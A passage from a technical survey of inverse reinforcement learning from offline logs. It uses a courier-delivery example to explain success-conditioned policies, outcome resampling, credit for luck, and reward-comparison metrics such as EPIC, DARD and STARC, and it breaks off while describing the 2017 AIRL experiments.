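where Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this the success-conditioned policy. When each action has only one possible result, Q(s, a) is simply V(s′). One reward then makes π₊ exactly soft-optimal without discounting: log b(a|s) at every step, with 0 for ending in success and −∞ for ending in failure. Apart from the outcome label, this reward contains only the recorded drivers' habits. If they take the motorway 80% of the time and the ring road 20%, and both are equally punctual, the motorway gets −0.22 and the ring road −1.61. The other rewards that fit differ from this one only by shaping terms.

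A score that resembles value can still be useful for training a policy. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, extended AIRL to cases where a user supplies examples of the finished task but no demonstrations. Their method, VICE, trains an AIRL-style discriminator to tell these success states from the states that the current policy visits. It treats values as logarithms of probabilities. If the task only has to succeed once, and p is the probability that it succeeds now, then

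exp Q(s, a) = p + (1 − p) E[exp V(s′)].

The exponential of VICE's value is therefore a probability of success, like V in the derivation above. Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, trained once to distinguish success states from states visited by a random policy, and with a learner that received the true success signal. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five trials. Lower is better.

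| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged walker | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Robot arm pushing an object, from images | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The walker began 3 metres from its goal, and the fixed classifier drove it further away. VICE avoids this by collecting new negatives as the policy changes, which an offline learner cannot do. On the two harder tasks, VICE did better than the true success signal, probably because a value-like score rewards progress before the agent first reaches the goal. That makes the score a good training signal, but the distances don't show that it matches anyone's preferences.

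### How far filtering improves a policy

Imitating successful trajectories improves a policy only partly. Suppose couriers choose equally often between two actions, one with a 0.9 chance of success and the other with 0.6. Overall, 75% of routes succeed. The better action accounts for 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 60% of these successes, and the worse one for 40%. A courier who copies these proportions succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 90% for one who always chooses the better action.

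Russo shows that the relative improvement from changing the action at any one state is exactly the variance of Q across the recorded actions there, divided by V². In the example this is (0.15 / 0.75)² = 4%, which raises the success rate from 75% to 78%. The improvement also equals the χ² divergence between π₊ and b, a measure of how much the two policies differ, so an analyst can estimate the benefit of filtering from the policies without test drives. If π₊ is almost the same as b, filtering gains almost nothing. In Russo's own example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and filtering closes only 1% of the gap to the better one.

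Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating the procedure converges to the best policy that uses only actions from the initial policy, since an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value grows only as log(1/ε). In the two-action example, the better action reaches 98% after ten rounds. For longer problems with discounting, their bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε that depends on the problem. Each round in these longer problems also uses the values of the latest policy, which an offline analyst has to estimate instead of measuring.

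Russo proves that exact conditioning on one fixed definition of success never lowers the success rate. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, study a related procedure that labels each trajectory with the outcome it achieved and then imitates the relabelled data. They find that existing methods of this kind do not necessarily improve the policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

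Weighting by outcome has produced much larger gains in experiments than the two-action example suggests. Hong and colleagues mixed small amounts of expert data into data from a random policy on four simulated locomotion tasks. The table shows the results of behaviour cloning when 5% of the data came from the expert, on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Task | Uniform sampling | Top 10% of returns | exp(return/α) |
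|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.31 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Hopper | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

When only 5% of the data is good, the top-10% filter fails because it also keeps random trajectories. With 1% expert data, the exponential rule also did poorly, scoring only 0.16 on Hopper. Cloning did better with exponential weights than with uniform sampling on 58 of the study's 62 datasets. The weighting also improved three offline reinforcement learning algorithms on the mixed datasets, but it made little difference overall on 30 standard datasets.

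These mixtures are a favourable case because a trajectory's return almost perfectly identifies the policy that produced it, so weighting by outcome can replace the missing expert labels. In a log from couriers of similar skill, outcomes don't distinguish one courier from another, and the gain is likely to be closer to Russo's 4%. Nguyen and colleagues report smaller improvements on standard locomotion datasets, of 18% and 8% for two methods that predict actions from the state and a desired return. Their approach also includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so the weighting may not account for all of the gain.

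### Crediting luck to actions

Selecting successful trajectories also selects for good luck. Suppose a courier rings a doorbell and the customer answers 60% of the time. The courier is certain to finish on time if the customer answers and has a 0.5 chance otherwise, so V, the chance of finishing on time, is 0.8 before the courier rings. Log V then changes by +0.22 if the customer answers and −0.47 if not, although the courier did the same thing in both cases.

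When the positive set comes from an expert, the probability of the next state cancels from the classifier's log-odds. Selection by outcome breaks this cancellation. Among the successful routes, the next state has probability

P(s′|s, a) V(s′) / Q(s, a),

so the customer answers on 0.6 × 1 / 0.8 = 75% of them. Anyone who fits a model of the dynamics to the successes alone will learn that customers answer 75% of the time. Russo warns against the same confusion. The states on successful trajectories reflect good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, and a policy that copies the actions cannot reproduce the luck. The trajectory model behind AIRL is optimistic about chance in the same way, and in VICE Fu and colleagues avoid this by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy change.

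With a classifier, hiding s′ fixes the problem. The ideal log-odds are then log Q(s, a) − log P(success). A second classifier that sees only the state gives log V(s) − log P(success), and subtracting this from the first leaves log Q(s, a) − log V(s). If ringing is the only available action, this score is zero whether or not the customer answers.

The logarithm also adds a bias. If an action from V = 0.5 leads with equal probability to V = 0.8 or V = 0.2, the average chance of success is still 0.5, but the average change in log V is −0.22. An agent that maximizes the sum of these scores will therefore avoid such gambles. Using V(s′) − V(s) instead gives an average of zero.

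With graded returns, luck can make the resampled policy worse than the original. In a minimal example from Hong and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0.6 and a risky one earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the analyst keeps only returns above 0.8, every remaining trajectory took the risky action. Their average return is 1, but a policy that copies them averages 0.5. If the log contains both actions equally often, the original policy averaged 0.55. Filtering raised the chance of a return above 0.8 from 25% to 50%, as Russo's theorem implies, but the goal should have been a higher average return. The exponential rule has the same fault. At α = 0.1, the risky action's average weight is 27 times the safe action's, so the resampled policy takes the risky action 96% of the time.

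Hong and colleagues therefore prove their guarantees only for deterministic environments. They also tested three classic control tasks in which each action had a 10% chance of being random, and weighting still beat uniform sampling. But this randomness is mild, and none of the tasks is built around a choice between a safe action and a risky one, where the theory predicts problems.

### Easy starts and good drivers

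Some trajectories succeed because they started well. Suppose half of the routes are short and succeed 90% of the time, and the other half are long and succeed 30% of the time, with equally good driving on both. Overall, 60% succeed, and three quarters of the successes are short routes. A typical step on a short route then scores about 0.41 and one on a long route about −0.69, because the classifier has learned to distinguish short routes from long ones. Outcome resampling has the same problem with medical records if the outcome is survival, since patients who were less ill at the start survive more often under almost any treatment.

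To correct for this, the analyst can resample within each starting condition, so that short and long routes have the same shares in the positive set as in the whole log. A success on a long route then counts three times as much as one on a short route. If each state belongs to only one kind of route, the ideal log-odds become log V(s′) − log V(s₀), which compares the courier's prospects at s′ with what was normal for that start. The weighting reduces the effective sample size, in this case from 60 successes among 100 routes to 45.

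A related method from Hong and colleagues subtracts the return expected from the starting state, estimated by linear regression, from the actual return before applying the exponential rule. On the locomotion tasks it performed about the same as the plain rule, probably because all the episodes start in similar states. Those results are therefore weak evidence about whether the correction works.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested more varied starting states, with datasets a twentieth of the usual size. Its method learns a separate weight for each state-action pair instead of one for each trajectory. The weights maximise the average reward of the reweighted data, while requiring that the data enter each state as often as they leave it. Without that constraint, the weights could favour rewarding states more heavily than any policy could visit them. The method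 clearly outperformed trajectory weighting on these harder datasets. However, the experiments again evaluated policies and did not compare the weights with a known reward for each step.

A log from several drivers has a similar problem, because V(s) then depends on who is driving. Suppose good and poor drivers complete the same number of routes and succeed on 90% and 50% of them, respectively. Good drivers take Elm Street on 80% of their routes and poor drivers on 20%, but the choice of street doesn't affect success. Routes along Elm Street succeed 82% of the time and the others 58%, so the classifier scores Elm Street higher by 0.35. Russo notes that when several policies produced the data, the state may have to include the whole history, since earlier steps help identify which policy is acting. If the log records drivers' names, it is simpler to resample each driver's routes separately.

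Matching works only for recorded conditions. If dispatchers gave easy routes to couriers they liked, and the log doesn't show which routes were easy, no choice of weights will separate the couriers' skill from the dispatchers' favouritism.

### Using the failures

An analyst who discards the failures cannot tell whether an action is common among the successes because couriers often chose it or because it worked better. In the two-action example, the better action had a 60% share among the successes. The successes would look the same if couriers took that action 60% of the time and both actions worked equally well. Dividing by b(a|s) distinguishes the two cases, but estimating b requires the failures too. The failures are also the only record of dead ends, because a state with V = 0 never appears on a successful route.

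Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, come close to an offline version of AIRL with outcome-based labels. Their method, TraC, splits a fixed dataset into two sets. The desirable set contains the safe trajectories with the highest returns, and the undesirable set contains all the unsafe ones and the safe ones with the lowest returns. A classifier then separates the two sets using the trajectory score

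Σ_t γ^t α log [π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)],

where π is the policy that TraC is learning and π_ref is a clone of the behaviour in the whole dataset. Each term measures how much more often π takes an action than the recorded drivers did. For the success-conditioned policy in a deterministic environment, this ratio is V(s′) / V(s), so a term has the same form as the change in log V. TraC uses the score to learn a policy and does not extract a reward from it.

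On 38 simulated tasks, TraC kept the average cost below the safety limit of 1 in all three groups of tasks. Cloning only the safe trajectories also stayed below the limit but earned lower average rewards, with 0.34 against TraC's 0.40 in one group, 0.52 against 0.61 in another, and 0.18 against 0.53 in the third. In a separate test on three tasks, training on both desirable and undesirable trajectories worked better than training on either alone. Undesirable trajectories alone gave very low rewards because they only show what to avoid. The comparison with past behavior also mattered, as the average reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71 when Gong and colleagues skipped the cloning of π_ref on one group of eight tasks.

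Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, do learn an explicit reward from successes and failures. They are concerned with *trap states*, from which no action leads to the goal, as when a robot pushes an object off the table. TW-CRL labels a state at step t with +w(t) if the trajectory succeeded and −w(t) if it failed, and a network learns to predict these labels. The weight rises from 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at its end, at step T:

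w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))^t, where f(t) = (e^{αt} − 1) / (e^{αT} − 1).

With T = 100 and α = 0.1, w is 0.29 at step 50 and 0.97 at step 70. Because the network minimises squared error, its ideal output for a state at step t is the average label, w(t) × (2V(s) − 1), where V(s) is the share of visits at that step that ended in success. This is again a value, weighted on the assumption that later steps matter more. The assumption suits traps that catch the agent late, but it puts almost no blame on an early mistake, such as a courier's first turn that ruins her route.

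Li and colleagues compared TW-CRL with six other methods on eight tasks, averaging over five runs. TW-CRL had the highest return on seven tasks and nearly tied for first on the other. In a maze with traps and varying goals, it scored 201, against 114 for the next-best method and 49 for AIRL. On an object-pushing task it scored −35 and AIRL scored −97, while on a simple hill-climbing task the two were almost equal. AIRL gave high rewards only to states in the demonstrations, while TW-CRL's agent also found a shortcut that no demonstration contained. Li and colleagues also tested removing parts of the method in two trap mazes. Using only successes or only failures slowed learning and slightly reduced the final return. Replacing the time weights with a constant 1 also made the results worse.

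Part of TW-CRL's advantage over AIRL comes from information in failed trajectories, which AIRL doesn't use. TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations but collects failures by running the current policy, so it isn't an offline method. Its labelling step would work on a fixed log that already contains successes and failures, but the experiments don't test this.

### Learning when no demonstrator is optimal

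Outcome resampling tries to construct an expert from imperfect data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* instead treats every demonstrator in the log as suboptimal. For each demonstrator k, the analyst declares a bound ε_k on how far that demonstrator's return could fall below the best possible return. A reward is feasible only if, under that reward, every demonstrator's return satisfies its bound. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint, so new data can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it.

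Suppose one courier knows the shortcuts in the north of a town and another knows those in the south, but neither drives an optimal route across the whole town. A reward that makes the northern shortcuts worthless could put the first courier outside her declared bound, and one that makes the southern shortcuts worthless could do the same for the second. Together they can rule out rewards that neither would rule out alone. The paper proves that the true optimal policy can be nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. This requires every badly wrong reward to be excluded by at least one demonstrator's declared bound.

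The feasible set still contains useless rewards, such as one that assigns every step the same number. The method therefore picks the reward that gives the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a deliberately poor baseline policy.

In a 20 × 20 grid world with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the true optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because maximum likelihood gives high rewards to common steps, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators do the wrong thing. A small language-model experiment similarly used five demonstrators, each of whom knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score was higher for the correct response than for a nearly correct one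 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The declared bounds are the weak point, because a bound can be so tight that it excludes the true reward or so loose that it excludes very little. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests tuning them, starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. A delivery firm could calculate a bound directly from a courier's on-time rate only if the true reward depended on punctuality alone, and then there would be little left to infer.

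## How a recovered reward is evaluated

Researchers know a simulator's reward, so they can hide it from the learner and later check how well the learner recovered it. A delivery log has no recorded reward, so only weaker checks are available. A recovered reward can also do well on one test and badly on another, because each test misses certain faults.

### Correlation with a known reward

The simplest test is the correlation between the recovered and true rewards over a sample of transitions. On the branching path, the true rewards are 0, 1, −0.2 and 1, and the shaped rewards are 1.8, −1, −0.2 and 1. Both lead to the same choices, but their correlation is −0.28. Their rank correlation is also negative, at −0.21.

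A small numerical distance between two rewards does not mean that they rank policies similarly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a tiny number makes it very close to its own negative, although the two still rank all policies in opposite orders.

Comparing a recovered reward with the true reward is fairer when both are normalised in the same way. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalises the true reward before computing the correlation, and reports separate figures for the states that a task visits and those that only other tasks visit. The figure for unvisited states shows whether the recovered reward still matches the true one beyond the data, which an overall average could hide. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* reports correlations of both values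 and ranks, and also tests the recovered reward by training a new policy.

For a dispatcher who wants to read individual step scores, though, the −0.28 is a fair warning.

### Removing shaping before the comparison

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It first converts each reward R to a standard, or *canonical*, form:

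C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. If the potential of s rises by 5, the reward for leaving s falls by 5, but so does the average reward for leaving s, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term cancels the constant that remains. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

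EPIC can distinguish two rewards even when they produce the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give an example in a small grid with a cliff. Two rewards have the same best route if every move works as intended, but if the agent can slip, the best route under one of them stays further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, but comparing trained agents only in the grid without slipping would show no difference.

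The distance also bounds the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Even under new dynamics, the agent loses at most 16K‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ) times the distance in return. Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K is the largest ratio of any transition's frequency under an optimal policy to its frequency in the comparison sample. With a uniform sample from a town of 1,000 junctions and three turns at each, K could be as high as 3 million. The theorem explains why a small distance is reassuring, but it is seldom practical for calculating the loss.

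Because S′ is independent of s, EPIC needs rewards for impossible transitions, such as crossing the whole town in one step. Gleave and colleagues included these deliberately, since a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a learned reward has no data on impossible transitions, so its values for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with a reward that equals a shaped copy of the true one on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In a navigation task, policies trained on this reward did just as well as those trained on the shaped copy, but the noisy reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64.

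Their alternative, the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), samples next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a possible successor of s and S″ a possible successor of s′. The pair in the last term may still be impossible, but it is much closer to something that could happen. On a robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences trained far worse policies than one learned by regression, with returns of 33 and 82. EPIC nevertheless put the preference-based reward closer to the truth (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD put it further away (0.064 against 0.050). DARD needs a model of the dynamics, although learned models gave similar distances in most cases. It is also sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robot control with very short time steps.

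### STARC and its regret bounds

Skalse and colleagues' family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also removes S′-redistribution, which covers any change to the reward that keeps the average for each state and action. One version fixes any policy π, computes its value V^π under the reward in question, and uses the canonical form

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s).

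The table applies this to the branching path, with a policy that turns left and right equally often.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to L | 0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| L to goal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| S to R | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| R to goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Canonicalization makes the two rewards identical, so the distance between them is 0. The canonical form keeps only the fact that left is better than right by 0.2. It doesn't preserve how much reward each step earned, so even a STARC distance of 0 is no reason to trust the original step scores.

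STARC then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case *regret*, the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. They show that EPIC gives neither bound on this regret.

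These guarantees apply to one set of dynamics at a time. Suppose the left-hand road becomes a dead end, and the shaped reward has been stored as one number per action. Under the new dynamics, the canonical values of left and right are −0.35 and 0.35 for the true reward but 0.55 and −0.55 for the stored one, so the distance between the two rewards goes from zero to its maximum. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be applied.

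Removing S′-redistribution is a problem for anyone who scores single transitions. If customers answer the door 60% of the time, STARC cannot distinguish a reward of 1 for an answer from a reward of 1.5 for no answer, because both have an expected value of 0.6. Treating them as equivalent is right for choosing actions, but it means a reward that credits couriers for luck can pass the evaluation. EPIC and DARD will generally distinguish the two rewards.

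Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The distance's correlation with the actual regret was 0.86 for the version of STARC above and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. The way of measuring size and distance also mattered, and one poor choice reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.05. Sampling noise can also distort the estimated distance. On a continuous robot-arm task, the estimate between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, though the exact distance is 0. The estimates did rank four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they are safer for ranking rewards than for judging one alone.

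### Which transitions to compare

All these results depend on the sample of transitions. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a maze reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage failed badly. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, because neither policy went near the spot. The distance was 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, because the expert's actions often got the agent around a wall and the random actions then took it off the expert's path. Gleave and colleagues recommend a sample that broadly covers plausible transitions.

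An offline log can rarely provide a full sample of transitions. In a 10 × 10 grid, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more conceivable transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measured how missing transitions affect EPIC in a world with eight states. They shaped a constant reward in 1,000 random ways and computed the canonical reward of one transition each time. It was always the same when the sample included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.8 with about a third of them missing and 7.4 with 77% missing. EPIC's usual estimator divides by the number of transitions that a full sample would contain, so missing ones distort the averages.

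Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance called SRRD, which averages over the successors that occur in the sample and adds terms to cancel the leftover potentials. In their grid tests, it identified shaped copies of a reward at much lower coverage than EPIC or DARD did. It still can't detect an error on a transition that is missing from the log.

### Training a new policy on the reward

A more direct test is to freeze the recovered reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and measure that policy's return under the true reward. This is stricter than reporting the return of the policy trained alongside the reward, because that policy needed sensible rewards only on the transitions it made. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well, but new policies trained on the final rewards failed.

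McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same gap for rewards learned from preferences between trajectory segments. On a simulated running task, training the original policy for longer during reward learning improved that policy but made new policies trained on the learned reward worse. They suggest that the well-trained policy produced almost only good segments, so the reward learned little about how a poor policy could improve. They found no significant effect of this kind in small grid-like worlds. If the effect does occur more widely, outcome resampling could also cause it when it leaves few failures in the data.

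A single training run's result may also be luck. In a two-room world, new policies trained on one reward network sometimes did much better than the original policy, and almost as often did much worse. Every new policy trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the original. The single networks gave spuriously high rewards to states that the data hardly covered, and averaging reduced these errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal results from retraining with new seeds in three environments, but in the glucose-monitoring one, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning.

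Low returns can also come from a failure of the training algorithm rather than of the reward. Training on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget helps separate these explanations.

Even a well-run test in the original environment will not detect reward shaping. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) describes AIRL's trained score as an advantage function, so the score can pass such a test without revealing anything about the expert's goals.

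Gleave and colleagues give a simpler example of what this test misses. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so the error doesn't show until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the worst option.

Testing a recovered reward in a changed environment can expose stored shaping, such as the 1.8 for turning left once that road is a dead end. It can also expose credit for luck. If customers begin to answer the door 90% of the time, a reward of 1 for an answer averages 0.9 per ring, while a reward of 1.5 for silence averages 0.15, so the two averages no longer match.

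One changed environment is not enough. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward that closely matched the true one in training gave quite different values after the researchers added a second goal block, yet it still produced a good policy. In another variant, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a return of zero. Villin and colleagues therefore judge a reward by its largest loss over a whole list of environments:

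max over P of [V_P(best policy) − V_P(policy trained on the recovered reward)],

where P is one set of dynamics and V_P is the value under the true reward, including the entropy bonus.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead makes the change gradual, lowering the chance that a task's preferred topic appears among the candidates. It reports the return as a fraction of the best achievable, with a random policy and a cloned policy for comparison. If the cloned policy, which copies the old behaviour, does just as well, the change was too mild to show any benefit from recovering a reward. Hao and colleagues note that errors in the new environment can come either from the recovered reward or from planning with limited data about the new dynamics.

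### Substitutes when nobody can run the policy

The training part of this test can happen offline. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from human preferences, labels every transition of a fixed dataset with it, and trains a policy on the relabelled data. On the D4RL benchmark, the results were comparable to those from the true reward. But measuring the policy's return there still requires a simulator. The test can also make a reward look better than it is, because many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions. If those actions are good, almost any reward will produce a decent policy. Repeating the training with constant or random rewards would show how large this effect is.

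*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the new policy's return from the log alone, without a simulator. One approach weights each recorded trajectory by how much more or less probable it is under the new policy than under the one that produced it. Wulfe and colleagues note that this is unbiased only if the policy that produced the data is known, and that its variance can be large. Suppose the recorded couriers chose between two turns equally often, and the new policy takes one of them 90% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2, and the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. After 20 steps, 100,000 recorded trajectories carry about as much information as five collected under the new policy.

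Regression models of value or dynamics have lower variance than importance sampling, but they introduce bias where the log has little data. *Doubly robust* methods combine the two. All of these methods need a recorded outcome, because estimating the policy's return under the recovered reward would only show that the policy is good at maximizing the reward it was trained on.

Another offline test is to fit the reward on some trajectories, compute its soft-optimal policy, and check how probable that policy makes the actions in other trajectories. Couriers on the branching path turn left 55% of the time, and the average log-probability of their choices is −0.69 under both the true and the shaped reward. Planning with the offline classifier's score, which includes a bonus for states that experts visit, leads to left turns 88% of the time and lowers the average log-probability to −1.02. The test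 detects this bias only if the analyst plans with the score. Converting the scores at each junction directly into choice probabilities would hide the bonus, because it is the same for every action there.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, instead measure how nearly optimal the expert is under the candidate reward r:

J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J* is the best possible return and J_E is the expert's. A gap of zero means that r belongs to the feasible set for an optimal expert, and a slightly larger gap counts as a near miss instead of an outright failure. On the branching path, the couriers' average return is 0.81 and the best possible is 0.9, so the gap is 0.09 under both the true and the shaped reward. A reward of zero everywhere has a gap of 0, which is better than the true reward's. An analyst should therefore also check that the reward separates good policies from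 bad ones. For imperfect experts, Lazzati and colleagues allow a declared range of gaps, much like the declared bounds in the method without an optimal demonstrator.

Because gaps in an offline log leave J* uncertain, Lazzati and colleagues also define robust versions of the measure. The amount of data their algorithm needs to reach an accuracy of ε grows as 1/ε², and it needs more when the log rarely covers relevant parts of the environment.

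### Checks without a known reward

If the reward for the same step changes greatly when the model is retrained with a new random seed, it is too unstable to interpret. Comparing the runs before and after removing shaping can help explain why. If the disagreement disappears, the runs probably learned different potentials. If it remains, that suggests overfitting or poor coverage. When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods or datasets by the distance between them, because larger groups are more likely to be correct. But methods can share a bias, and so can runs with different seeds. Every run will reproduce the bonus for states the experts visit, because that bonus comes from the data.

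Splitting the data is a stronger check than changing the seed. Whole trajectories should stay together, since neighbouring steps are so similar that putting them in different halves would inflate agreement. Nyanhongo and colleagues ran a similar test, inferring several rewards for each agent from separate sets of trajectories, then using a nearest-neighbour classifier to identify the agent behind each reward. With AIRL rewards and SRRD as the distance measure, the classifier was right 94% of the time in a drone-combat simulation and 63% of the time on MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records. This shows that the rewards contain something stable about each agent, but it could be a habit as easily as a preference.

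For a reward trained on outcomes, the analyst can also shuffle the success labels among trajectories and repeat the whole procedure. The shuffled labels carry no information, so the ideal score is the same for every transition. By chance alone, the real labels would produce a better result on held-out data than all of 99 shuffles only 1% of the time. Shuffling within groups of similar routes rules out the possibility that the classifier has only learned which routes are easy. A good result still doesn't show that the score is a reward rather than a value.

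To test whether a recovered reward only predicts success, the analyst trains a plain classifier V̂(s) to estimate the probability of success from each state. For each transition from s to s′, the analyst then compares the reward with log V̂(s′) and with log V̂(s′) − log V̂(s). If the reward closely follows either one, the adversarial training has probably produced a success predictor that takes more compute to train than the classifier. If it doesn't, the unexplained part could be a preference or noise, so the analyst should check whether it recurs across data splits.

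People can also label individual steps, provided the instructions specify whether to judge the decision or its immediate reward. Taking a slow lane to reach a fast road, for example, is a good decision with a poor immediate reward. Labels for good decisions therefore test AIRL's score f, while labels for immediate reward test its reward network g. Raters should not see how the trajectory ended, because people judge a sensible risk more harshly when they know it failed.

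### Predicting the outcome that sorted the data

It is circular to train a reward on trajectories sorted by success and then cite its higher values on the successful ones as evidence that it is good. The change in log V, for example, sums to −log V(s₀) on every successful route and to minus infinity on every failed one. This total separates the two groups perfectly even if the couriers had no preferences and chose their turns at random.

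Testing on held-out trajectories removes the benefit of memorisation, but the task is still to predict the outcome that defined the positive set, so a good result shows that the estimate of V generalises. A harder test also holds out the policies that produced the trajectories. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), which concerns rewards for robot manipulation, does this with 250 episodes from two policies that supplied none of the training data. People gave each episode partial credit, and the test checks whether the average reward ranks episodes in the same order as people did and separates full successes from the rest. The researchers also used this benchmark to choose how much training data to use, so the benchmark is not entirely independent. Its labels apply to whole episodes, and a score that resembles value could do well on them.

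A better design for a delivery log would set aside entire couriers or months until the method is final. The analyst would score only the first half of each held-out route, so that the last few steps can't reveal the result, and give a plain success classifier the same half. Only what the recovered reward predicts beyond that classifier should count in its favor. Ideally, it should also predict something that wasn't used in the sorting, such as which of two roads a courier will take when both are equally likely to get them there on time.

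The table shows which faults each test can detect. "No" means that a reward with the fault can still pass.

| Test | Shaping | Bias towards states experts visit | Credit for luck | Overfitting | Poor coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation with the true reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | On new transitions | On transitions outside the log |
| EPIC or DARD | No | Yes | Yes | On new transitions | With a broad sample |
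| STARC | Only with changed dynamics | Yes | Only with changed dynamics | On new transitions | With a broad sample |
| New policy, same environment | No | Often | Rarely | Often | Where the policy goes |
| New policy, changed environment | Often | Often | If outcome probabilities change | Often | Where the policy goes |
| Off-policy evaluation | No | If the variance allows | Rarely | If the variance allows | No |
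| Held-out action likelihood | No | After planning again | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Reward Compatibility | No | Sometimes | Rarely | On new expert data | Partly, in robust versions |
| Seeds and data splits | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | Often |
| Shuffled outcomes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Plain success classifier | If the potential is log V | No | No | No | No |
| Human step labels | Yes | Yes | If raters don't see the ending | On new trajectories | Only on labelled steps |

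## Experiments in simulated control tasks and games

The first AIRL experiments compared recovered rewards with the true reward and trained new policies on the recovered rewards. Most later experiments in simulators measured only a policy's return.

### The 2017 AIRL experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on their random worlds of 16 states, where any action in one state earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0. With a state-only reward network, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When the network also took the action as input, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, the soft advantage. They then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies on both rewards. The policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

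They also ran two larger tests. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, passing a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, they trained a new policy on the frozen reward in the changed environment. For comparison, they tested a policy trained by GAIL, the imitation method, in the changed environment without retraining it. The table shows mean scores over five runs, and higher is better.

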